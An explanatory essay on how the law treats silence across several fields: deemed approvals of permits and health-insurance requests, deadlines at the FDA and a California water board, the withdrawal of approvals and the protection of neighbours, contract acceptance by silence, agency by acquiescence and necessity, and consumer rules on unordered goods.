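The Turlock and Modesto irrigation districts needed new federal licences for hydroelectric projects on the Tuolumne River, and in January 2018 they asked California's water board for certification. Just before the one-year deadline, the board refused without prejudice because the necessary environmental review was not finished. The districts applied again in 2019, and the board refused again in the same way in 2020. The districts argued that the board had in effect failed to act, but in *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022) the D.C. Circuit ruled that the board had acted by refusing each request within a year.

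The districts were therefore in much the same position as an applicant that withdraws and resubmits every year, except that the board didn't need their cooperation. EPA's new ban does not cover protective denials. It may even encourage them, because a state that can no longer ask for a withdrawal has one fewer option when the year is nearly over, though this too is a prediction. BAAJA's stricter standard for refusals could make protective denials harder to defend in court, but overturning one would not supply the missing environmental review.

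A protective denial at least tells the applicant where it stands, and the state can list what is missing. It also keeps a dam or pipeline from going ahead without the state's review, which Congress meant to ensure by giving states a veto. In comments to EPA published by the California Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general similarly cited Congress's policy of protecting the states' primary responsibility for their waters. Routine denials do harm, because the applicant has to pay for a new application every year and the deadline achieves nothing.

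### What happens just before a deadline

The opposite response is to approve a request without examining it properly. This is hard to detect from a single file, because a hurried approval looks like any other. Researchers have found better evidence in drug approvals, where later safety problems are some indication of how good a decision was.

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. A missed deadline does not approve the drug, but the agency promises to meet a set share of its deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals had become concentrated in the weeks before the deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

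For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

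Neither study randomly assigned drugs to deadlines. The FDA may take longest over the drugs with the most doubtful safety data, in which case some of them would have caused problems no matter when it approved them. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult cases too, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 2012 study also found signs in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review.

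These effects were measured, unlike the forecasts about BAAJA, but under a rule with a weaker penalty than deemed approval. They can't show whether an authority would rush more if silence counted as approval, or refuse more often instead. The studies covered only drugs that the FDA approved, so they provide little evidence about refusals.

The FDA's deadlines also came with fees that paid for more reviewers. Decisions became much faster during the 1990s, but because the deadlines and fees arrived together, it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. A state water agency that gets a stricter deadline and no extra staff has to examine each project less closely or refuse the ones it can't finish reviewing in time.

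## Undoing a deemed approval and protecting third parties

An authority that has missed its deadline may still conclude that it should have refused. Whether it can reverse the deemed approval depends on the approval's legal status, which may be as firm as that of a written permit or much weaker. One German court interpreted the same health insurance provision both ways within about four years.

### One patient, two readings

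Under section 13(3a) of Germany's Social Code Book V, in force since February 2013, a statutory health insurer must decide on a request for treatment within three weeks, or within five if it asks for an expert opinion and tells the patient. An insurer that needs longer must write to the patient in time and explain why. If it gives no sufficient reason, the treatment counts as approved, and the insurer must reimburse a patient who then obtains the necessary treatment privately.

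The Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht, or BSG) at first treated this as a full approval. In BSG (2016), a patient applied in December 2013 for 25 sessions of psychotherapy. The insurer consulted an expert without telling him, so it had only three weeks to decide, and it refused three weeks after that deadline. He paid for 24 sessions himself, and the court made the insurer reimburse the full 2,200 euros.

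The court held that such a patient could demand either the treatment or the money for it. The insurer could withdraw the approval only if the conditions for a deemed approval had never been met or no longer applied, even if the patient had no claim to the treatment under the ordinary rules. It was enough that he could reasonably think the treatment necessary and that it was not obviously outside what statutory insurance covers.

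Another patient's case began under this reading and ended under the one that replaced it. In February 2016 his neurologist applied for Fampyra, a drug licensed only for walking difficulties caused by multiple sclerosis. The patient had cerebellar ataxia, but the neurologist said an earlier trial of the drug had clearly improved his walking. Because the insurer told the patient it was consulting the insurers' medical service, it had until the end of March to decide. It refused on 17 May, after an unfavourable opinion.

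Two courts ordered the insurer to supply the drug because it had missed its deadline. Neither had to decide whether the patient was entitled to a drug outside its licence. In BSG (2020), the Federal Social Court set aside the appeal court's judgment and abandoned its earlier reading. It held that a deemed approval lets the patient buy the treatment and claim the cost, but does not oblige the insurer to provide the treatment itself. The insurer still has the right and the duty to decide on the original application.

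Suppose the patient had bought a pack of tablets in June 2016, after the refusal. The insurer would have to reimburse him if he was in good faith, meaning that he neither knew that he had no claim to the drug nor was grossly negligent in not knowing. A refusal does not by itself put a patient in bad faith, even if it rests on a medical opinion. He would be in bad faith only if he ignored an overwhelming case against his claim. The court applies this test to each purchase, so he could be in good faith in June but not a year later. Once a refusal became final, the insurer would not have to pay for any further packs, but he would keep the money for those he had already bought in good faith.

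The court sent the case back to the appeal court to find out whether the illness was serious, whether any other therapy was available and whether the data offered a well-founded prospect of success. More than four years after the insurer missed its deadline, the patient still did not know whether the insurer had to supply the drug.

The court based its new reading partly on the rule's placement under the heading "reimbursement of costs" and on a similar provision for disability benefits. It also argued that deemed approval exists to put pressure on insurers, and that the legislature did not want to give patients treatment they otherwise had no right to. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves patients who cannot pay in advance with very little. The court had cited such patients in 2016 as a reason for granting the treatment itself. In 2020 it accepted that many of them could not use the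 remaining right, and regarded this as a consequence the legislature had tolerated.

The timing of the reversal also mattered to other patients. Two weeks before the reversal, the Munich social court ruled for a woman who wanted art therapy for trauma (SG München, *Kunsttherapie aufgrund Genehmigungsfiktion*, 2020). On appeal, the Bavarian higher social court held that limiting a deemed approval to a right to reimbursement did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equality (LSG München, *Krankenversicherung*, 2021). According to a June 2021 ruling, another division of the Federal Social Court also follows the new reading (BSG, 2021).

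The right to reimbursement now depends closely on whether the patient relied on the insurer's silence. In March 2021, the court denied reimbursement to a patient who had committed to buying the treatment before the deadline passed (BSG, 2021). He would have bought it whatever the insurer did, so its silence did not cause the expense.

However, insurers cannot easily avoid the rule by denying a request just to meet the deadline. In LSG München's *Genehmigungsfiktion bei "vorläufiger" Leistungsablehnung allein zur Fristwahrung* (2020), an insurer refused a request because documents were missing and it could not meet the deadline, but promised to decide again later. The court held that this refusal was unlawful and did not prevent a deemed approval. American courts were more favorable to the California water board, which refused certification every year because a review was unfinished.

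The 2020 reading protects what a patient has already spent but lets the insurer stop paying for future purchases. This works well for tablets, because each pack is a separate purchase. It would work badly for a house, because the owner cannot keep only the part built so far.

### How long an authority can change its mind

For permits, legislators mostly limit how long an authority has to withdraw a deemed approval and on what grounds it can do so. The table lists the main rules, with the Dutch rule as it stood in 2013.

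| Rule | Time limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| France, general rule | Four months after the approval | The approval was unlawful |
| France, building permits | Three months after the approval | The permit was unlawful |
| Italy, Article 21-nonies | Normally six months after the approval | The approval was unlawful and the public interest requires annulment |
| Germany, section 48 | One year after the authority learns of the facts that justify withdrawal | The approval was unlawful; the authority may owe compensation |
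| Germany, section 49 | One year, counted in the same way | The approval was lawful, but a listed ground such as changed facts applies |
| Netherlands, special rule | Six weeks after notice of the approval | Withdrawal is necessary to avoid serious consequences for the public interest |

France used to have different rules for withdrawing written decisions and deemed approvals. In 2001 the Conseil d'État gave authorities four months to withdraw an unlawful written decision. For deemed approvals, de Graaf and Hoogstra write that the time limit depended on whether third parties had been informed. If they had not, the authority had two months to withdraw the approval. If they had, it could withdraw the approval for as long as third parties could challenge it in court. In either case, it could also withdraw the approval while a challenge was pending.

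A new French code on relations between the public and the administration replaced this arrangement. According to Desprairies, its articles on ending administrative decisions took effect on 1 June 2016. Article L. 242-1 now gives an authority four months to withdraw an unlawful decision that creates rights, whether the decision was written or arose by silence. Article L. 424-5 of the planning code gives a mayor only three months to withdraw an unlawful building permit, including one that arose by silence. After that, the mayor can withdraw it only if the permit holder asks.

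Italy has shortened its period for annulling unlawful approvals three times. Article 21-nonies of Law 241/1990, added in 2005, let authorities annul an unlawful decision within "a reasonable period". For authorisations, the legislature capped this at 18 months in 2015, 12 months in 2021 and six months in December 2025. The authority must also have a public-interest reason and consider the interests of the recipient and of anyone the decision harms. It can act after the deadline if the applicant obtained the approval through declarations that a final criminal judgment has found to be false.

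Suppose a municipality doesn't answer an application to build a three-storey house where the local plan allows two, and the project is deemed approved on 26 April 2026. Italian courts now accept that silence can approve such a project. The municipality has until 26 October to annul the permit; under the 2015 rule it would have had until October 2027. A municipality that was too busy to read the application in the spring may well be too busy to review it by the autumn, so the shorter period gives the owner the most protection when the authority is unlikely to have noticed the third storey.

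German law treats a deemed approval under section 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act like a written one, so sections 48 and 49 of the Act apply. De Graaf and Hoogstra stress that the authority's delay is not in itself a ground for withdrawal, because the deemed approval would otherwise be worthless. Markard's *Aufhebung von Verwaltungsakten* explains that section 48 treats unlawful approvals differently depending on the kind of benefit they grant. An authority generally may not withdraw a decision that grants money if the recipient's reliance on it deserves protection. It may withdraw a permit, but it has to compensate the holder. Under section 49, it can revoke a lawful permit on a listed ground, usually only for the future.

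The German one-year period starts when the authority learns of the relevant facts, as it does under the Bavarian version of the rule, BayVwVfG's *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts*. For a deemed approval, this may be years later, because an authority that never opened the file may learn what it has approved only when a neighbour complains. A German permit holder therefore has less certainty than an Italian one, but a better claim to compensation.

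### The applicant's reliance and the neighbour's interest

An applicant who waits until the deadline and then starts building has done what the law allowed. The authority caused the problem by not answering, and the applicant may have already borrowed money and signed contracts. If the authority could withdraw the approval at any time, no sensible bank would lend to an applicant who relied on it.

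An official who grants a permit is at least supposed to consider the neighbours' loss of light or the noise. After a deemed approval, the neighbours, who also did nothing wrong, may have to live with a building that nobody assessed. De Graaf and Hoogstra doubt that even detailed rules on withdrawal can remove the legal uncertainty in such cases.

Compensation partly resolves this conflict, because the authority can protect the neighbours without making the applicant pay for the authority's failure to answer. Dutch law also requires the authority to pay for the damage if it revokes or changes a deemed approval on its own initiative. But the cost may discourage a small municipality from withdrawing a permit it should withdraw.

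In both countries, the result changes if a third party has challenged the approval. The Dutch authority owes no compensation when it revokes an approval because of a neighbour's objection. In Germany, a permit holder cannot plead reliance if the authority gives way to a third party's pending challenge (Durner 2021, *Bestandskraft, Widerruf und Rücknahme von Verwaltungsakten*). This is fair as long as the holder knows about the challenge, because an owner who then continues to build is knowingly taking a risk.

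Environmental damage is harder to deal with in this way. A neighbour whose garden loses its sunlight has a personal reason to sue, but draining a marsh may not affect any neighbours. German courts generally hear third parties only about their own rights, although some laws also let environmental associations sue. Where nobody can sue, the only protection left is the authority's power to withdraw the approval, so a short time limit on that power does more harm than in a dispute between neighbours. Compensation is also of little use, since paying the developer does not restore the marsh.

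### Learning of a decision that nobody wrote

The period for challenging a written permit usually starts when the authority publishes it or sends it to the people concerned. A deemed approval arises without a document, so the period has to start from some other event.

In the Netherlands, that event is the notice the authority has to send after a deemed approval. Suppose the approval of a workshop takes effect on 29 April. If the authority gives notice on the last permitted day, 13 May, the neighbours have six weeks from then, until 24 June, to object. The owner could therefore run the workshop for eight weeks and still face a timely objection. If the authority, having already failed to decide on the application, also fails to send the notice, the six weeks do not start.

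In Germany, the period for a challenge starts when the neighbour becomes aware of the approval, which may be when the owner starts to use it or when the neighbour receives the authority's written confirmation. A cautious owner therefore has a reason to obtain this confirmation and make sure the neighbours see it before spending much money, so that the period starts. A Californian builder has a similar incentive to notify the neighbours, but does so before the deemed approval exists, in order to obtain it.

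French law generally allows two months after notice of the approval to challenge it. When de Graaf and Hoogstra wrote, that time was in principle unlimited if notice was missing or incorrect. For building permits, the planning code requires the holder to display a sign on the site, even if the permit arose by silence. Neighbours have two months to challenge the permit, counted from the first day of a continuous two-month display, and nobody can seek annulment more than six months after the building is complete.

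The mayor's deadline for withdrawing a permit and the neighbours' deadline for challenging it can therefore fall on different days. If silence grants a permit on 26 April, the mayor can withdraw it until 26 July. If the owner puts up the panel only in August, the neighbours can still go to court, although the mayor can no longer withdraw the permit. The neighbours may then have to sue to correct a mistake that the mayor would have been willing to correct in June.

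Neighbours who challenge a deemed approval also have no reasons to contest, because the authority gave none. If courts annulled every approval that lacked reasons, no deemed approval would survive a challenge, and some Dutch lawyers argue that the legislature cannot have wanted this. French law offered a compromise in 2013. A party could ask the authority for its reasons before the deadline for a challenge. If the authority did not reply within a month, the party could sue at any time, and the court would have to annul the approval.

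If a Dutch court annuls a deemed approval, the authority must decide on the application again. If it misses the new deadline, the application is not deemed approved again.

### When the building is already finished

A neighbour who gets a building permit annulled may still be unable to have the building demolished. Under Article L. 480-13 of the French planning code, a civil court can order the owner to demolish a building that complies with its permit only if an administrative court has first annulled the permit. In most cases, the building must also be in one of the protected areas listed in the code. Elsewhere, the neighbour may receive only damages.

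Under Italy's building code, by contrast, the default after an annulment is to restore the site to its earlier state. But if the municipality explains why it can neither cure the procedural defects nor restore the site, it imposes a fine equal to the market value of the works. An owner who pays in full can keep the building as if it had a valid permit. Both laws can prevent expensive and sometimes wasteful demolition, but they also give a developer a reason to finish quickly.

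In July 2026 the government of Malta proposed to deal with this problem before construction begins, by suspending planning permits that are appealed. The proposal concerns planning permits generally rather than deemed approvals specifically. According to The Malta Independent's *Planning permits would be suspended if they are appealed* (2026), a developer can currently start work as soon as the permit is granted, even if someone appeals. This can also hurt buyers who had no part in the dispute. Prime Minister Robert Abela said that some people had spent their life savings on property that a developer completed during an appeal and that later turned out to be illegal.

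Under the proposal, an appeal would automatically suspend the permit. The developer could not build, demolish, excavate or change the use of the site until the planning tribunal, or the Court of Appeal if the case went further, had made a final decision. A public electronic register would show which permits were suspended. The first hearing would take place within 30 days of the appeal. This deadline matters because automatic suspension also lets a neighbour with a weak case stop a lawful project by appealing, and a slow tribunal would encourage appeals meant only to cause delay.

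The Shift, a Maltese news site, quotes the government's admission that an appeal can become practically worthless once excavation or construction has taken place. It also describes two gaps in the proposal: the Cabinet could lift a suspension on grounds of public interest, and a challenge to that decision would not stop the works unless the court issued a specific order. Without such an order, an objector to a project the Cabinet favoured would be in the same position as now, with a right to appeal while the works continued.

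The new rules would also apply only to permits decided after the law takes effect. The Shift, citing unnamed sources, reported in August that the Planning Authority was rushing large projects through so they would escape the suspension. If true, this resembles the rush before deadlines at the US drug regulator, except that the authority would be hurrying to avoid a safeguard. Parliament had not enacted the proposal at that point.

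Automatic suspension on appeal would change a deemed approval more than an ordinary permit. An official has considered the project at least once before granting a written permit, but with a deemed approval the appeal would lead to the first examination by anyone. The owner could build only as long as nobody objected, so the rule would work much like a no-objection procedure, and neighbours would need to hear of the approval before construction began.

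## Silence in contract and agency law

Deemed approval is one way to enforce a permit office's duty to answer applications. Someone who receives an offer from another private person usually has no such duty, so contract law starts from the rule that silence is not acceptance. Most exceptions concern people who did have a reason to speak. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, including what an agent may do when the principal has not answered or cannot.

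### The uncle, the nephew and the horse

In December 1860 Paul Felthouse, a London builder, talked to his nephew John about buying one of his horses. The uncle thought he had bought it for £30, but the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). On 2 January 1861 the uncle offered to split the difference at £30 15s and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine".

The nephew did not reply. On 25 February he sold his farming stock at auction. He had told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that the horse was already sold, but Bindley forgot and sold it for £33. The uncle sued Bindley for conversion, which means dealing with another person's property as if it were one's own. To win, the uncle had to show that he owned the horse on the day of the auction.

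The uncle won £33 at trial, but the Court of Common Pleas set the verdict aside in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had no right to impose a sale on his nephew just because the nephew did not write back to refuse. The uncle's letter was an open offer, which he could withdraw until the nephew accepted it in writing. The nephew had decided to sell at £30 15s, but he had not told his uncle or done anything to bind himself.

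Two days after the auction, the nephew wrote to his uncle and referred to the horse as one "I sold to you". Willes thought this letter was probably the first acceptance. He held that even if it confirmed an earlier bargain, it could not take effect retroactively against someone who had dealt with the horse in the meantime.

The court thus accepted that the nephew had agreed but still found no contract. The uncle's lawyer had argued that assent need not be in writing and that the nephew's instruction to Bindley proved his assent. This is a good argument, and the usual reason for the rule fits these facts badly, because the nephew was not trying to escape a sale he had never wanted. Mr Justice Keating thought there would probably have been "some difficulty" if the dispute had been between uncle and nephew.

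The rule makes more sense if the nephew wanted to keep the horse. If the uncle's letter had worked, the nephew would have had to write back just to keep his own property, and anyone else could have made him do the same the next day. An offeror may give up their own right to hear an answer, but they cannot impose a duty to reply on the other person. (Businesses that send out unordered goods try to impose the same duty, and consumer law has separate rules against it.)

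### The rule in two modern texts

The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods governs many sales between businesses in different countries. Under Article 18(1), "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance" (quoted in a digest of court rulings by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission). The words "in itself" mean that silence can still count as acceptance when combined with other factors. Butler and Mueller (2016), in *Acceptance of an Offer*, explain that this can happen if the parties have a practice of treating silence as acceptance. UNCITRAL also cites a 1992 ruling in which a federal court in New York found that the parties' earlier dealings created a duty to answer an offer.

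In the United States, the main text is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces section 69, under which a failure to reply counts as acceptance only in three cases:

- The person takes the benefit of services, had a reasonable opportunity to reject them, and had reason to know that the provider expected payment.
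- The offeror has given the person reason to understand that silence can mean yes, and the person intends to accept by staying silent.
- Because of previous dealings or for some other reason, it is reasonable to expect the person to say so if they do not intend to accept.

Under a separate paragraph, someone who treats the offered property as their own is generally bound by the offered terms unless those terms are manifestly unreasonable.

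The second case fits the facts of Felthouse almost exactly. The uncle had written that silence would be enough, and the nephew intended to accept, so an American court could well find a contract between them. An offeror still cannot bind an unwilling person this way, because a nephew who did not intend to sell would owe nothing.

It is hard to prove what a silent person intended. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, notes that silence remains ambiguous even if the offer invites it. A less honest nephew could have waited for the horse's auction price and then claimed whichever intention suited him. John Felthouse's instruction to Bindley is unusually good evidence of his intent because he gave it before anyone knew that price.

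### When a silent party should have spoken

Earlier dealings can create a duty to reply. In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a supplier sent eelskins to a whip maker, which kept them for some months without telling him that it did not want them. He had sent skins in the same way four or five times before, and the company had accepted and paid for them. The jury found that the new skins met the company's requirements.

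Justice Holmes held that in these circumstances the delivery obliged the company to do something about the skins. If it kept them for an unreasonable time without saying anything, a jury could treat its silence as acceptance. He added that conduct that implies assent counts as assent, whatever the person was thinking. The whip maker had behaved as if it agreed, though it may never have done so, whereas John Felthouse had agreed without giving his uncle any sign of it.

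Holmes said that a stranger could not make someone a buyer by sending them goods. In *Wheeler v. Klaholt*, decided in 1901, a shoe buyer relied on that remark, but the court replied that the parties were not strangers and that the seller had not foisted the goods on anyone. The earlier dealings also limit what a buyer can accept by silence. If the supplier had sent ten times the usual number of skins, four or five ordinary deliveries would have been poor evidence that the company wanted them.

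The duty to speak can also fall on a party that asked for the offer. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (Tennessee Supreme Court, 1919), a travelling salesman took an order from a country store in March 1917 for goods including 50 barrels of meal. The storekeeper could not cancel the order, but the order would bind the seller only once the seller's Memphis office accepted it. The salesman visited the store about once a week and never mentioned the order. After 61 days the storekeeper asked for the meal, and the seller replied that it had not accepted the order. Prices had risen by about half in the meantime.

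The court held that the seller's unreasonable delay amounted to acceptance. Otherwise, a seller could solicit orders, hold the buyers to them and wait to see which orders turned out profitable. The argument for deemed approval is similar, because both rules stop a party from benefiting from its own delay. The seller could fairly object that the storekeeper knew he had no contract until Memphis accepted. But the storekeeper, unlike Paul Felthouse, had no way to withdraw, and the seller had a chance to refuse every week.

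Someone who accepts a benefit may also have to pay for it without having said yes. *Exceptions* (2016), an online textbook chapter, gives the example of a carpenter who offers to repair a collapsing porch, then works on it for two days while the owner watches and says nothing. The owner has to pay, because he could easily have told the carpenter to stop. He would not have to pay if he had been on holiday and had no chance to refuse, or if the carpenter was a neighbour who often helped out for nothing, which would give him no reason to expect a bill.

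Sales on approval work similarly, according to Chest of Books' *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, an extract from Williston's treatise. A buyer who takes goods on trial and keeps them beyond a reasonable time has agreed to buy them. Because the buyer accepted the trial and knows the goods are there, keeping them is much better evidence of agreement than ignoring a letter.

Sometimes the person who later stays silent has chosen what silence will mean. Suppose the nephew, John Felthouse, had written, "If you don't hear from me by Friday, the horse is yours." The objection to his uncle's letter would not apply, because the nephew would have set the deadline himself and would know how to stop the sale. Section 69's third exception is broad enough to cover this case, though the section does not list it separately. If the nephew fell ill on Wednesday and forgot, his silence would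 no longer show that he still wanted to sell, but it would be fair to hold him to the sale because he had invited his uncle to rely on his silence.

German law goes further between merchants. Suppose two companies agree by telephone on a sale of steel, and the seller promptly sends a letter confirming the terms. Unless the buyer objects without delay, the contract generally has the terms in the letter, even where they differ from what the parties said on the telephone. This rule does not apply if the seller deliberately misstated the agreement or departed from it so far that no one could expect the buyer to consent.

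The German rule is easier to defend than the uncle's letter because the parties have already negotiated. The buyer can check the letter against its own notes, and because it is a business, it can expect such letters and arrange for someone to read them. The risk is that a busy clerk files the letter unread and the buyer is bound by a price it never accepted.

Merchants also use these letters to confirm changes to an existing contract. Perales Viscasillas, in *Modification and Termination of the Contract (Art. 29 CISG)*, explains that under the UN convention silence alone does not count as acceptance of such a change either, though it can in certain circumstances. Under the principles collected in Trans-Lex, a compilation of international commercial law, silence counts as acceptance where a trade usage requires the recipient to reject an offer. A foreign buyer's silence may therefore not have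 the effect a German seller would expect at home.

### Authority from repeated acquiescence

An agent normally gets authority from the principal's instructions. But if the principal knows that the agent keeps doing something and does not object, the agent can also gain authority to do similar things in future. For example, a shop assistant might order about £200 of packaging every month without asking. The owner sees the invoices, pays them and says nothing. After six months, the assistant can reasonably conclude that the owner wants her to continue.

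The owner must know what the assistant has been doing. If the invoices go straight to an accountant and the owner never sees them, the owner has not acquiesced. The assistant's belief must also be reasonable, so the assistant gains no authority from invoices she has hidden. The authority covers only similar acts, so she could buy £220 of packaging but not a £5,000 printer.

In an 1880 South African case summarised by LawLibrary, a firm had used the same brokers for several similar transactions. It then told them to sell no more than 1,000 sacks of meal, for at least 27 shillings a sack, and they sold 1,500 sacks at 26s 6d. The court held that the earlier jobs had not made the brokers general agents, so the firm could reject the sale. Hiring brokers several times does not show that the firm knew they were exceeding their instructions and let it pass. The firm had also set a clear limit, and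 an agent can hardly treat silence as permission to go against an express instruction.

A longer and broader relationship can give an agent wider authority. *Agency* (2018), an index of English and Scottish cases, summarises *Jones v Phipps* (1868), in which an agent had managed an estate as if it were his own for many years, with his principals' authority. The court held that this authority included giving a tenant notice to quit. The index also includes *Hamilton v Dixon* (1873), in which a Scottish judge thought it obvious that an agent needs direct approval for each transaction that gives away the employer's goods. A pattern of ordinary dealings cannot authorise acts so clearly against the principal's interests.

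A principal who has led a third party to believe that an agent has authority is also bound if the third party relies on it, according to legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*. Suppose the shop owner tells her assistant to stop ordering packaging but does not tell the supplier, whose invoices have been paid for six months. If the assistant places another order, the supplier could probably hold her to it. The assistant would still have disobeyed her, because the rule that protects the supplier does not give the assistant permission to order.

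### Silence after the agent has acted

A principal can ratify an agent's unauthorised act, which usually makes it count as authorised from the beginning. Conduct can amount to ratification without a signed statement. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a principal rejected a purchase because its agent had made it without authority, but the seller insisted on the contract. The agent then took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to the principal, who dealt with them and accounted to the seller for them at the contract price. The court held that this conduct ratified the purchase, despite the principal's earlier rejection.

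Silence can have the same effect if the principal knows what happened and has a fair chance to object. Suppose the shop assistant buys the £5,000 printer and the owner finds out the same week. The owner can return it within 30 days but says nothing until the 30 days are over. The seller and the assistant can reasonably take her silence as approval. In the dispute over the meal, the Tennessee Supreme Court remarked that even when an agent has acted without authority, the principal must accept or reject the benefits promptly.

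To ratify the purchase, the owner must know the material facts about it, such as what the assistant bought, the price and the other main terms. If she thinks the assistant rented the printer for £50 a month, her silence does not ratify a purchase for £5,000. Ratification requires the principal to know about the particular act she is accepting, while authority by acquiescence requires her to know about the agent's earlier practice, from which the agent infers what she will allow next time.

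Silence is also weaker evidence of approval when the act cannot be undone. If the assistant had shredded the shop's old accounts instead of buying a printer, the owner might say nothing because complaining would not bring them back.

An agent who acts first and hopes for ratification takes a risk, because the agent has no authority at the time and the principal may refuse to approve the act. If the principal refuses, a third party who made a contract with someone falsely claiming to act for a principal can sue that person under *Collen v Wright* (1857), another decision in *Agency*. Ratification also generally cannot take away rights that others acquired in the meantime, much as the nephew's letter could not make Bindley liable for a sale he had already made.

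### When the principal cannot be reached

English law generally does not reward people who help others without being asked. The UK Supreme Court, in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), quoted a judge's 1886 warning that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Agency of necessity is an exception that lets someone already responsible for another person's property bind the owner to a transaction the owner never approved.

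The classic case is a ship's master with a damaged cargo in a distant port. The main conditions are:

- An emergency makes the act necessary.
- The agent cannot communicate with the owner in time to get instructions.
- The agent acts for the owner's benefit and does what a prudent person would think best.

The second condition is strict. In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), which *Agency* summarises, the court held that a master may not replace the owner's will with his own judgment if he can reach the owner. This applies even if the master knows more about the cargo and would probably make the better decision.

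*Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874) does not meet these conditions, though it is often cited as an example of agency of necessity. Mr Swaffield sent a horse by rail to Sandy station. It arrived late at night, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. The next morning he failed to collect it, and he would give instructions only if the company accepted all responsibility for keeping and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the cost of the stable.

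The company might have had an emergency on the first night, with a horse on the platform and no owner. But it was in contact with Mr Swaffield afterwards and had four months to get an answer. The UK Supreme Court concluded that there had been "no emergency and no agency". The railway company won its money for a different reason. It still had a duty to look after the horse once the journey was over, and doing so required spending money, so the owner had to pay. One of the judges said in 1874 that the alternative was to leave the horse at the station or on the high road.

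The House of Lords applied this reasoning to a cargo of wheat in *The Winson* (1982), which the Supreme Court also discusses. After a ship ran aground in the South China Sea, salvors stored part of its cargo in warehouses in Manila to keep it from rotting. They asked the cargo owners' solicitors to take delivery and got no answer. The owners argued that the salvors could not claim necessity, because the owners had never been out of contact. Lord Diplock replied that an agent must show that communication was impossible only when binding the owner to a contract with someone else. The owners' failure to give instructions was enough for the salvors to recover the cost of preserving the wheat.

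So an owner's silence can support only a limited claim. The salvors could charge for the warehouse, and the railway company could charge for the stable, but they could not have sold the wheat or the horse just because the owner had not replied.

In the Court of Appeal case *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), the railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London by way of Weymouth. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a railway strike then held up the unloading. The company found that some of the tomatoes were going bad, decided that they would not reach London in saleable condition, and sold them in Weymouth without asking the owner.

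Unlike the stabled horse, the tomatoes were close to an emergency, and selling them may have been sensible. But the company could have contacted the owner when the ship arrived, so it had no authority to sell and had to pay damages. If asked, the owner might have sent a lorry, found a better buyer or agreed to the same sale.

### Silence and lack of time

An agent who asks for instructions in an emergency, hears nothing and acts anyway is justified by the emergency, not by the silence. Suppose a warehouse freezer fails at eight in the morning and a customer's fish inside will spoil by noon. The keeper calls and emails the customer, gets no answer, and at eleven pays a neighbouring firm to store the fish in its freezer. The unanswered calls show only that the keeper could not get instructions in time. The keeper does not need to believe that the customer agreed, and moving the fish would be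 just as justified if the telephone lines had been down and the keeper could not ask at all.

Suppose instead that the freezer works, and a buyer offers a very good price for the fish if the keeper accepts by noon. The keeper emails the customer, gets no reply and sells. The deadline is real here too, and waiting could cost the customer money, but the fish are safe and the keeper's job was to store them. The customer's silence did not authorize the sale unless the customer had agreed beforehand that silence would be enough or had knowingly accepted similar sales in the past.

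Even in the first case, the emergency does not justify every act that might help. If a neighbour's freezer is available, the keeper can move the fish there, so selling them is not necessary. If the customer calls back at half past ten and says to leave the fish where they are, the keeper can no longer rely on necessity to move them on the customer's behalf.

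## Consumer and privacy limits on consent by inaction

Under contract law, a seller cannot treat a stranger's silence as agreement to buy, but this protects only people who know they can ignore the offer. A household that receives a parcel and a bill may pay just to avoid trouble. Consumer and privacy law therefore has stricter rules for businesses that deal with large numbers of people. Recipients can keep unordered goods without paying, and a pre-ticked box on a website does not count as consent. Subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels are generally lawful, provided the customer agreed to this at the start.

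### Goods that nobody ordered

Suppose a company mails six unordered wine glasses to an American household, with a note demanding their return or $40 within two weeks. Under ordinary contract law, the household owes nothing if it leaves the box in a cupboard. If it drinks from the glasses, it may have to pay, because it is treating the offered property as its own.

The U.S. Code's *Mailing of unordered merchandise*, section 3009 of title 39, removes this risk. The household may keep, use or throw away the glasses without owing anything. Mailing them is an unfair trade practice, and the company may not send a bill. The two exceptions are free samples marked as such and goods that charities send when they ask for donations. Even these must carry a clear statement that the recipient may treat them as a gift, according to *Unordered Merchandise*, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),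 which enforces federal consumer protection law.

Article 27 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, says that consumers don't have to pay for goods they didn't order and that their silence doesn't count as consent. The article also covers unsolicited services, digital content, gas and electricity, which consumers can't easily return.

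Under both laws, the business that tried to exploit the silence bears the consequences, whereas under deemed approval the authority that stayed silent bears them.

### Boxes ticked in advance

The German company Planet49 ran online promotional games. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box by which users agreed to cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. The cookies collected information for advertising the products of Planet49's partners. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and the case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which summarised its ruling in *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019).

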